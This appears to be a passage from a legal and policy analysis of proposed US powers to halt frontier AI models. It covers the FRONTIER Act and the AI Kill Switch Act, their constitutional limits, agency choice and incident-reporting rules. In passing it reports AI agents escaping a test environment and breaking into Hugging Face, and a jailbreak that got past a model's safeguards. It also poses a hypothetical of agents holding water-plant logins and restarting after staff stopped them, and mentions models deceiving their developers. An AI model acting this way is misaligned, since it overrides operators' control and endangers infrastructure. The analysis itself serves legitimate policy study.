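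The bill is much weaker against people who misuse a model. If tests showed that a model would obediently guide an amateur through making a pathogen, without hiding anything, Homeland Security probably could not act until people had died. Based on what is public, the bill could not have stopped Fable 5 in June either, because Amazon's researchers had got past the safeguards in a test and nobody had reported an attack.

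An order could require a company to stop running the model, cut off all users or only some accounts, or shut the system down. Within 90 days of enactment, Homeland Security would have to make rules requiring companies to maintain the technical means to do these things. When writing the rules, it would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model's responses, disabling one ability, or moving customers to an earlier version. With such measures, a hospital, for example, might get a slightly worse model instead of none. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary impose a narrow restriction, but a company that had never built the controls might be unable to carry one out quickly.

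These milder measures are meant for a "credible risk" of an incident, so the rules might make a company slow its model down before an incident happens, when the Secretary could not yet issue an emergency order. A better design would let the Secretary order the milder measures on evidence of a credible risk and keep the shutdown power for actual incidents.

The bill covers systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. This would exempt a start-up with no sales and probably a developer that gives away its model's weights. A large business that builds its product on another company's model could be covered, because the definition includes companies that operate a system "that incorporates" the technology. Homeland Security would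 revise these definitions every year and could lower the thresholds, which Commerce could not do under the FRONTIER Act.

Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day, after a hearing in either case. The bill creates no criminal offence. It also excuses any violation that results from a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this provision would give a company whose off switch failed in an emergency 30 days to repair it without penalty. The provision is probably meant for smaller faults, but it should exclude emergency orders.

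### Internal use under the Kill Switch Act

If a company sells a model that its own staff also use, an order to shut the model down would stop both uses. The bill probably doesn't cover a model that has never been released, because it applies only to companies that make "such technology" available to others and earn money from it. Broadband Breakfast also describes the covered systems as those offered to third parties.

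Government lawyers could argue that a company qualifies through the products it sells, and that its unreleased models then count too if they cost enough to train. The definition of the technology, taken alone, supports this argument because it mentions only the cost of computing. A judge could accept the argument, but would have to overlook the link between the company and "such technology".

The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so Homeland Security could argue that OpenAI's agents were no longer red-teaming because they left that environment when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still undergoing structured testing, which the bill does not define. The exclusion is easier to defend because the draft is dated eight days before OpenAI disclosed the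 break-in.

The hypothetical company Larkfield shows how large this gap is. Its agents held logins for water plants and restarted after staff had stopped them, which is close to what Lieu and Moran want to prevent. But Homeland Security probably could not have issued an order, because Larkfield had not released the model. The FRONTIER Act clearly handles internal use better.

### Getting an order lifted

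A company would have 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider, and the department would have five days to answer. No answer would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, and the bill does not expressly require it to ask for reconsideration first. The company might therefore get to court on the first day, while one under a provisional FRONTIER order could wait up to 45 days. The bill also does not restrict the court's ordinary power to suspend an order during the case.

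But the company would have no right to a hearing on the facts or to see the department's evidence. The order would have no expiry date, and the department would have no express duty to lift it once the danger had passed. A company that finished repairing its model in the fourth month would have missed both deadlines. It could still ask the department to lift the order, and perhaps sue if the department refused, but the bill would not require officials to answer quickly.

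### The testing framework and the White House accord

The executive order of 2 June directed agencies to design a voluntary testing scheme for new models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had not published the framework by 13 October, when the article appeared, so it was unclear which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, and whether participating developers could still share models with foreign governments. If they could not, the public might lose the benefit of work like that of the British researchers who found weaknesses in Fable 5.

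The executive order gives no official the power to block a release. But a developer that remembered the events of June might well submit its model and wait for approval, even if the law did not require it. This pressure resembles licensing, but an ordinary licensing system at least gives applicants published criteria and a way to appeal. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot check whether it includes either.

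The White House accord of 29 September is also voluntary, so it gives no one legal authority to order a halt. A company that broke its promises might anger the president or embarrass itself, but it would not break the law.

| Proposal | Who decides | Before or after harm | Internal use | Duration | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Before, if the risk is imminent | Covered | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | Hearing within the department; court after a final order |
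| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | After an incident, though most kinds require no harm | Covered for models on sale; probably not for unreleased ones | No limit | Reconsideration within 5 days; federal appeals court |
| Testing framework | The developer, under government pressure | Before release | No power to stop it | Up to 30 days of government access before release | None published |
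| White House accord | The company | No power to order a halt | No power to stop it | Not applicable | Not applicable |

It is unclear whether the American AI Security Act, a bill reportedly introduced on 18 September, would let officials stop a model.

### Proposals to stop more than one model

Several Democrats and the independent senator Bernie Sanders want broader powers. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public. The abilities that define superintelligence in the bill include getting into secured systems without permission and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down, according to Crowell & Moring. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would prohibit models that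 can improve themselves until the government has safeguards in place, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorized systems.

Under these plans, Congress would decide in advance what must stop, so officials would not need to find that a particular model was dangerous. That would avoid a dispute over the evidence in each case, but it would also stop developers whose models may be harmless.

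Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would instead require AI companies to hold federal charters and renew them every 10 years. Government staff would test high-risk systems in isolated facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order emergency shutdowns, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Mining law similarly lets an inspector on site clear a mine, but mine inspectors can see most of the dangers underground, while an AI inspector might need days of tests before knowing whether to order a shutdown.

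### Which agency should hold the power?

Commerce has the best claim to expertise because its Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests advanced models. But Congress has never authorized the center. The June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have authorized it and given it $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Without a statute, a future Secretary could shrink or close the office whose advice is most needed. The new Under Secretary might not fill this gap, because the FRONTIER Act would also require that official to write many rules and license private assessors.

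CISA knows a great deal about cyberattacks and the systems that run power grids and water plants, so it would be a natural choice if the main danger were agents breaking into networks, as they did in July. It has less obvious expertise in judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. It also has political opponents, and Roll Call (2026) reports that objections to the agency have helped delay the long-term renewal of a law that lets companies share information about cyber threats.

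The main objection to giving Commerce these powers is that its Secretary is supposed to help American companies sell their products. The department's record on AI chips has strengthened this objection. By May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to Lau and colleagues. It also spent months investigating an Nvidia customer, Megaspeed, for suspected smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted the department's agents and the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions.

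Yet in June the same Secretary cut off an American company's best products, even though this hurt the administration's export programme. Commerce's role in promoting trade evidently does not always make it reluctant to act. A greater worry is that a Secretary might be lenient with a favoured company and harsh with one that had quarrelled with the president. Moving the power to Homeland Security would do little to prevent this, because its Secretary is also a political appointee whom the president can dismiss.

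An independent agency run by commissioners with fixed terms might resist that pressure better. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan has proposed an independent AI safety agency. But fixed terms may protect commissioners less than they once did. In May 2025, the Supreme Court let President Trump keep members of two independent boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals.

A new agency would also take time to hire staff, which is presumably one reason Sanders and Casar would pause development until theirs existed. A commission that had to assemble and vote would usually act more slowly than one Secretary. Lutnick acted within a day in June, although he did not have to prove much.

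On balance, Commerce seems best placed to issue the first order, provided that Congress authorizes its testing center and requires the Secretary to consult the center. Insulation from politics matters more at the appeal, when there is time to examine the evidence. A reviewer outside the department could provide that insulation without slowing the first order, as the National Transportation Safety Board does when it hears appeals from pilots and airlines.

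### Support for the FRONTIER Act

Less than a week after Trahan and Obernolte introduced the bill, Trahan's office published *What They're Saying*, a collection of ten statements of praise from policy groups and experts. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still saw flaws. Trahan's staff chose the statements, so they are not a fair sample of opinion.

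Few of them deal with the power to halt a model. The Alliance for a Better Future, an advocacy group, did welcome the "meaningful emergency response authority". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised the bill as light-touch and said it would build a system of audits and disclosure "rather than micromanaging model development". That description is surprising, because the bill would let the Secretary stop development altogether. He may expect officials to use the emergency power only as a last resort.

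Some safety groups want officials to have more power and to be able to use it earlier. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, asked Congress to let officials push companies to fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". *Congress moves at tech pace* makes a similar complaint. Developers would have to report some incidents that caused no harm, so officials would hear about many problems but could act only on the largest. Another group's response, ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), was less favorable.

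Trahan seems to have listened. Her outline of 19 November would let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, and would create an Office of AI Security within Commerce. A correction order could prevent the need for a halt, and would suit a serious fault that does not yet pose an imminent risk. Depending on the details, though, an official might be able to block a model indefinitely by rejecting one repair after another, without ever finding an imminent risk.

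The leading developers do not appear to have taken a public position on the halt power. In June, before the bill existed, Anthropic supported a fair statutory process for blocking unsafe deployments, but this did not cover internal use. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, says large developers already favour disclosure and outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Anthropic and OpenAI also helped shape state laws with such requirements. Their support for reporting and audits does not mean they would accept a Secretary who could stop their research.

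Public-interest groups and the states have mostly argued about preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. The June draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, among the groups that scrutinized this provision. Rep. Trahan's office says Public Knowledge now backs the bill because the July version overrides fewer state laws. We can't infer from these positions what civil-liberties groups think of letting the Secretary shut down a service that millions of people use to write and read.

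In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would use the freeze in court to get state laws struck down. The July bill would still override state rules on audits, incident reports and disclosure of catastrophic risks, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan does not list halt orders among the subjects the bill would take away from states. A state might therefore try to create its own halt power, but a developer would argue that federal law did not allow it.

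The White House does not appear to have taken a public position on the FRONTIER Act either. In February it told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on frontier AI, which later died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). That bill would have required safety plans and incident reports and was much milder than the FRONTIER Act. But the administration may have objected more to a state making the rules than to the rules themselves, and its order against Anthropic shows that it is willing to stop a model.

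### The bill's progress, and what happens in January

Trahan and Obernolte released their 269-page draft on 4 June, then split it so each part could go to the committee responsible for its subject. Eleven bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. The FRONTIER Act went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where it has moved more slowly.

Kelley reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, who was pressing for a September committee vote, also wanted to add language on containing models following the Hugging Face break-in. By 17 September, Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November. He told Saxena that Congress could combine the pieces into one bill and vote on it in December. The hearing does not seem to have taken place by the beginning of December.

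Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, which gave them a reason to wait. Rebecca Kern, a reporter at The Capitol Forum, told Broadband Breakfast that they could push for stronger safeguards in 2027 instead of accepting concessions in the current Congress. Lieu wants to move faster, and said on 9 November that Congress could pass his kill-switch bill before the session ends. Nine days later, House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, the fourth-ranking post in their leadership. His bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November.

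If the two bills lapse on 3 January, their sponsors could reintroduce the same text that day, but each bill would get a new number, co-sponsors would have to sign up again, and committee work would start over. Trahan could also introduce her rewrite in place of the July text, with or without Obernolte.

She may still need Republican votes. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 votes normally needed to end debate on a bill. If President Trump vetoed the bill, Democrats would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override him. A version that lost Obernolte's support might pass the House easily but fail in the Senate for lack of a few Republican votes.

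## Constitutional and other legal limits

An express statute would settle whether the Secretary can halt a model, but the company could still argue that a particular order violated the Constitution. Its best claims would probably be about free speech and retaliation, while claims about lost property and jury trials look much weaker. The FRONTIER Act would also make section 8 the only federal means of stopping a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, although an official could often avoid that restriction by giving a different reason for stopping it.

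### Are a model's answers speech?

Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects an AI model's output. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother's lawsuit against a chatbot company over her son's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a company makes an expressive choice if it lets a language model decide which posts to remove.

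A company could reply that its staff choose what a model learns and which requests it refuses, much as an editor decides what to print. Its users also have a right to receive information, which does not depend on whether a machine can have rights.

Even if a court accepted that code is speech, the legal challenge could still fail, because the government can regulate what software does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court in New York agreed that computer code is speech but still barred a website from posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The argument for regulation is even stronger for model weights, since hardly anyone reads them and their main use is to run the model.

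Whether the First Amendment limits an order to stop a model would depend largely on the Secretary's reason for it. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York officials wanted to close an adult bookshop because of prostitution on the premises, and the Supreme Court saw no First Amendment obstacle because the closure had nothing to do with the books. An order against Larkfield, the invented company whose agents held logins for water plants, would be similar. An order against a model that explains how to make a pathogen would be different, because the danger comes from what the answers tell people. The government could still win such a case, since *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) upheld a law that stopped people from teaching terrorist groups how to use international law, even under a more demanding test than in *Arcara*.

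### Stopping a release in advance

Judges are most suspicious of prior restraints, orders that forbid speech before it happens. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government's most useful precedent is *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a judge in Wisconsin barred a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. No higher court ruled on the order, because the government dropped the case after others published similar information.

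*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) is a bigger problem for the Secretary. Maryland required cinemas to get a censor's approval for every film, and the Supreme Court struck the system down because the censor did not have to go to court promptly to justify a ban. If judges applied that rule to AI models, a provisional order would be very unlikely to survive, since it can last 45 days without ordinary court review. The government would answer that Maryland's censors judged what a film expressed, whereas the Secretary would judge what a model can do. That argument works well for Larkfield's agents but less well for the pathogen model.

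The government would also cite *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would shut down TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech. It applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not to burden much more speech than necessary. The Court held that preventing China from collecting data on 170 million Americans was such an interest and that the law met the test. It gave substantial weight to the government's predictions about national security.

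So the government can close a huge channel of communication for security reasons without passing the strictest test. But the Court stressed that its ruling was narrow. Congress had singled out TikTok and given the owner 270 days to sell, whereas the Secretary could issue a halt order alone and with immediate effect. The Court also relied on the danger to users' data, not on the government's other argument, that China might manipulate what users saw. An order based on a model's answers is closer to that second argument. A careful Secretary would therefore block only the dangerous answers where possible.

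A halt on internal use raises fewer speech problems. The company could cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Court treated both creating and spreading information as speech. But much internal use consists of agents writing code and running experiments, and halting it would not take away anything the public was reading. A developer that wants to publish its weights would have a stronger claim, because it is offering the public something to study and alter. But wrongly allowing publication would also be the hardest mistake for a court to correct, because nobody can recall published weights.

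### Safety or punishment?

The government cannot halt a model to punish its developer's opinions, even if it could halt the same model for safety reasons. In 2026, two courts considered how to distinguish these motives after Anthropic refused to lift its two limits on military use of its Claude models. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic had to file two lawsuits because the Pentagon made the designation under two statutes, one of which sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, as Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains.

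On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) requires the company to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's action would deter an ordinary person from continuing, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. If it does, the government must prove that it would have taken the same action without that speech, not just that it could have.

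Lin relied partly on officials' words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and the Pentagon, in its memo justifying the designation, had complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Officials had also acted as if they did not believe their own warning. Three days before the announcement, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply the military, and just after the designation a senior official told the company that a deal was "very close". The penalties also went far beyond the stated risk of sabotage, since they covered agencies with no role in national security.

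On 25 September, in the other lawsuit, a D.C. Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected its contract terms, not because of anything the company had said in public. The Pentagon had put up with years of Anthropic's advocacy and kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits on AI. Lin had taken the continued negotiations as a sign that officials did not really fear sabotage, while the majority took them as a sign that officials did not mind the criticism.

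Both inferences are reasonable, and the timing does not settle the matter either. The announcements came a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly rejected the Pentagon's terms, but Hegseth had already set 27 February as the deadline for accepting them. The two courts also reviewed different measures. The Washington case concerned only the Pentagon's own systems and contracts, and an order that narrow is easier to defend as a safety measure. Lin was also considering a government-wide ban and an attempt to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

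On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A think tank aligned with Trump urged the judges to refuse (Foretek (2026), *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Morse wrote on 20 November that a rehearing was likely, because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse (2026), *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Meanwhile, Lin's permanent injunction and the D.C. Circuit's ruling, which rest on different statutes, both stand.

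The Washington ruling matters more for halt orders because the FRONTIER Act sends ordinary challenges to Washington. A company might still try to sue in California, since the bill's exception for constitutional claims preserves the jurisdiction of "a court of the United States" without specifying which. Judges there typically let companies look beyond the agency's official file for evidence of a constitutional violation, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California notes. At a section 8 hearing, the company would see only the information the Secretary relied on, which is unlikely to include evidence of hostility, such as an angry email about its chief executive.

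In either place, a judge would want to know whether officials had treated a similar model from a friendlier company the same way. The government might argue that a real danger makes that comparison unnecessary. Under *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019), people arrested with probable cause usually cannot claim retaliation, but the Supreme Court made an exception for conduct that police do not usually arrest people for.

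The June order looks suspicious by that standard, because other companies' models could apparently find the same software flaws, and Just Security saw no clear reason why Commerce had singled out Anthropic. However, the order came within a day of Amazon's warning, and Commerce withdrew it after Anthropic improved a safeguard. An administration mainly interested in punishment could have kept it in force longer. A retaliation claim over the order would probably have been weaker than the one over the Pentagon's designation.

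Congress could make such claims easier to decide by requiring the Secretary to state in each halt order whether comparable models have the same dangerous ability and, if they do, the reason for not halting them too.

### Compensation for lost business

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A company could sue for compensation under this rule, normally in the Court of Federal Claims, but could not use the suit to get its model back.

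In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), a planning agency had barred building on land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months. The Supreme Court held that a temporary ban is not automatically a taking. Courts must weigh the owner's loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the nature of the government's action. But the Court suggested that a ban of more than a year might deserve special scepticism. A provisional order and one final order would together last at most about 135 days, and a halt would exceed a year only during a third renewal.

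The Court reasoned that land recovers its value when a ban ends. An AI company could argue that its model would not, because a model that leads the market in March may be obsolete by December. The government's best reply is *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958). During the Second World War, officials had closed gold mines so that the miners would work on more useful metals, and the Court denied the owners compensation because the government had not taken over the mines. Halting a dangerous model is easier to justify than closing a harmless gold mine. A company would probably lose unless the Secretary had kept renewing an order for a year or more on poor evidence.

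If the government seized the weights for its own use, the company would have a strong claim to payment, but Section 8 does not authorize such a seizure.

### Penalties and the right to a jury

The Securities and Exchange Commission fined a hedge fund manager for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that he had a right to a jury, because a fine meant to punish fraud resembles the lawsuits that juries decided when the states ratified the Seventh Amendment.

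The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this problem because the Attorney General would have to sue for penalties in federal court, where the company could ask for a jury. Under *Tull v. United States* (1987), the jury would decide whether the company had broken the order and the judge would set the amount. The AI Kill Switch Act would be more vulnerable if Homeland Security held the penalty hearing itself.

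Larkfield might still object that its jury would have very little to decide. Once the order was final, jurors could consider whether L7, its halted model, kept running on 20 April, but not whether L7 was dangerous, because section 8 bars anyone from reopening the order's validity in a penalty case. Larkfield could argue that the Secretary had therefore decided the most important fact in a case about punishment. The government would reply that the halt order prevents harm and punishes no one, and that judges have always issued preventive orders without juries. The government would probably win, particularly if Larkfield had been able to challenge the order in court first.

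Criminal defendants would have more protection. In *Southern Union v. United States* (2012), the Court held that a jury must find any fact that raises the maximum criminal fine, including the number of days a violation lasted. Prosecutors seeking a fine for each day of disobedience would therefore have to prove each day beyond a reasonable doubt.

### Who decides what "imminent" means

A law can be unconstitutionally vague if people cannot tell what it forbids. "Present or impending" is unclear, but a company would owe penalties for disobeying an order, not merely for running a model that later turned out to present an imminent risk. The order must describe the restrictions and include a timeline. A vagueness claim would succeed more easily against a badly written order than against the statute. For example, Larkfield could fairly complain that an order to "stop unsafe use of L7" is vague.

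Since *Loper Bright*, judges have had to decide for themselves what a phrase like "present or impending" means. The Secretary's reading might still persuade them, especially if the department adopted it early and applied it consistently. Commerce would therefore benefit from publishing its interpretation before the first emergency, because judges are likely to give less weight to a definition that first appears in a brief defending an order.

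Judges may read the law broadly even though they no longer defer to the department. In the Anthropic case, one statute's definition of a supply chain risk covered sabotage, malicious tampering, data theft and anything else that would "otherwise manipulate" a product. The D.C. Circuit's majority held that a company can "manipulate" its own model by training it to refuse tasks, even with good intentions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the neighbouring words limited "manipulate" to subversive or deceptive acts. Judges could easily divide in the same way over the meaning of "present or impending".

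Once judges had settled what the law meant, they would usually defer on the facts. The majority accepted Hegseth's finding that no milder measure was reasonably available, because checking Claude's uses one system at a time would have been slow, expensive and uncertain. It relied partly on past refusals, even though Anthropic had already resolved them (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)). The Secretary of Commerce would not have to make a finding about milder measures.

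### The exclusivity clause

Section 8(l) of the text from the U.S. House of Representatives is meant to stop officials from avoiding these procedures. It covers any federal action, including one by the President, that is intended to limit a developer's work with a frontier model or has that effect. If officials take such an action "in whole or in substantial part" because of an imminent catastrophic risk, they must use section 8. If they don't, the restriction is unenforceable and the developer can sue.

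The June order would satisfy the first half of this test. The bill's definition of deployment includes making a model available in "foreign commerce", so barring foreign customers would limit deployment even if Anthropic had kept serving Americans. The second half is harder to satisfy because Lutnick's letter cited the risk from foreign military intelligence. An official who wrote the same letter under the FRONTIER Act would be citing a diversion risk, not a catastrophic one.

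Anthropic could reasonably point out that officials feared diversion because of what a foreign service might do with the model, and that David Sacks, a presidential adviser, had described the jailbreak in terms of a cyber weapon. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected an earlier Commerce Secretary's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the evidence showed that he had contrived it. The limits on judicial review of export controls would probably not prevent a similar inquiry here, since section 8(l) creates its own right to sue.

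But Anthropic would also have to show that officials were worried about harm on the scale set by the bill's definition. Lutnick could reply that he had never estimated the damage, or that he feared the slow loss of American secrets rather than a single disaster. He would probably win unless internal messages showed otherwise. In most cases, therefore, the clause would not cover the stated fear of foreign diversion.

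This gives officials a bad incentive. A Secretary with strong evidence of a catastrophe would have to follow section 8, which requires a hearing and sets time limits, while one with weaker evidence could describe a smaller danger and avoid both requirements by using export law. Congress could close much of the gap by applying the clause whenever an official cites a model's dangerous abilities, whatever the expected scale of the harm. But Commerce might then struggle to use ordinary export controls to keep a dangerous model's weights out of China.

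| Federal action | Would section 8(l) block it? |
|---|---|
| Commerce uses export law and cites an imminent catastrophic risk | Yes |
| Commerce uses export law and cites foreign diversion, as in June | Probably not, unless the company proves that catastrophic risk was a substantial reason |
| The Pentagon removes a model from its systems because it distrusts the supplier | No, because the reason is different |
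| An official telephones a company and asks it to withdraw a model | Unclear: a threat might count as an "action", but a court cannot make a mere request unenforceable |

The clause also bars courts from reading any other law as authorizing such an action unless that law expressly refers to section 8. This could not fully bind a future Congress, because a later law can override such a requirement by clear implication, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012). If Congress later passed the AI Kill Switch Act without mentioning section 8, Homeland Security could argue that Congress had plainly meant to give it a separate power.

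### The President's own powers

A President might claim that the Constitution lets him stop a dangerous model regardless of what Congress has enacted. Judges would probably begin with *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), which concerned President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a President's power is "at its lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. The President can then succeed only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot limit. Section 8(l) would put the President in that position because it expressly names him.

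Presidents rarely win in court when they disregard a statute. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court let the executive disregard a law about how passports described Jerusalem, because only the President can recognize foreign governments. But regulating American companies is normally Congress's job, so a President who ordered Larkfield to stop training its next model would probably lose, especially since the Secretary could issue a provisional order the same day.

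The President would have a stronger case if an attack had already begun. Suppose a hostile state had stolen L7 and was using it to disable missile-warning systems. The President could order the military to attack the servers in that state, and section 8(l) would not apply, because it protects only a developer's own activity. If the attack was running through Larkfield's American servers, he might also claim power as commander-in-chief to disconnect them. Judges would be reluctant to stop him during the attack, but much less reluctant if the servers were still offline a month later.

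### Companies abroad

An order would bind all of a developer's affiliates, and the bill makes no exception for foreign ones. But American courts presume that a federal law applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. The bill applies to companies in "interstate or foreign commerce", and the Supreme Court held in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010) that a general reference to foreign commerce does not overcome this presumption.

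The presumption would not help Larkfield much if its engineers in California ran L7 on rented servers in Ireland, because the Secretary would be restricting what they did in California. A judge could order the company to switch the servers off. An Irish subsidiary with its own engineers and copy of the weights would have a better argument, but the court could still order the American parent to use its control over the subsidiary, and penalize the parent for refusing.

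A wholly foreign developer would be harder to reach. The Secretary could probably stop a French company from offering a halted model to Americans, but the bill does not clearly authorize an order to stop training in France. If Congress wanted the Secretary to have that power, it would have to say so clearly, and the French government would surely object.

Foreign courts can also obstruct a halt order. The US Treasury once told Fruehauf, an American maker of truck trailers, to stop its French subsidiary from supplying trailers bound for China. The subsidiary's French directors sued, and in 1965 a French court appointed an administrator to run the company and complete the contract. A European court might do the same for an American AI company's subsidiary if its hospital customers depended on a halted model. The parent could then say that it had lost control of the subsidiary, which would be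 a good defence to penalties but would leave the model running.

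## Practical limits on making a halt work

A halt order helps only if officials learn of the danger in time, judge it correctly and can stop the relevant copies of the model. Even a halt that works can do more harm than it prevents.

### How the Secretary would find out

The FRONTIER Act has fairly strong rules for reporting accidents and much weaker ones for dangers that have not yet caused an accident.

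The text from the U.S. House of Representatives would require any frontier developer, however small, to report a "critical safety incident" to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has happened. It lists four kinds: unauthorized access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It does not define loss of control, so a company could argue that an agent that left its test environment for an hour was never out of control.

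The 72-hour reporting period begins only when the company understands what has happened. OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July, but OpenAI didn't connect them to the break-in until 20 July. A report would have been due on 23 July, 12 days after the break-in began. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours, so that agency might know two days before Commerce does.

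Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from earlier sections, discovers in testing on 2 January that its model L7 can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. This result is alarming, but it is not an incident, because nobody has misused L7 and it has not escaped anyone's control. How soon Larkfield must tell the department depends on its revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

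| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Regular reports on internal use | Longest delay if there is no incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other frontier developers | Below either "large" threshold | None | No limit |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Risk summary, normally every 3 months | About 3 months to reach the Under Secretary; no deadline for telling the Secretary |
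| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | The same summary, plus a private assessor's report at least every 6 months | About 3 months to reach the Under Secretary; about 6 months and 3 days to reach the Secretary |

If Larkfield is a large developer and sent its last summary on 1 January, the next is not due until about 1 April. The Under Secretary must review it, but has no deadline and no duty to pass a warning to the Secretary. The Under Secretary can also agree to a slower reporting schedule.

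Only the private assessors, or IVOs, must go directly to the Secretary, and they have 72 hours to do so after deciding that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The six-month figure assumes that the danger arose just after one assessment and that the assessor noticed it only while finishing the next. An assessor who monitored the company continuously, as the bill intends, would notice sooner, but one who thought the danger was real but not yet imminent would not have to refer it to the Secretary.

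If Larkfield is in the smallest group and keeps L7 in-house, the Secretary might never hear about the test. An employee could report it through the bill's confidential channel, but that channel is meant for incidents, the Under Secretary does not have to read reports from the public, and the bill does not protect the employee from being fired.

The warnings would also start later than the power. Section 8 has no delayed start, so the Secretary could issue an order on the day the bill became law. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to open the reporting channels and write the rules for assessors, and the largest developers would then have to hire an assessor within a year of the first suitable licence being issued. The first referral might therefore come 18 months after the bill became law.

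Congress could close much of this gap by applying the 72-hour rule to serious test results. Large developers would already have to set risk thresholds in their published safety frameworks, and the rule could require a report when a result crossed one. Companies might respond by raising their thresholds, so the Under Secretary would need to set minimum standards for the thresholds.

### Whether Commerce could judge the danger

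Officials could probably make the preliminary determination needed for a provisional order within a day or two if the company's own report contained the facts. The full finding, due by day 45, would be much harder for the department's current staff.

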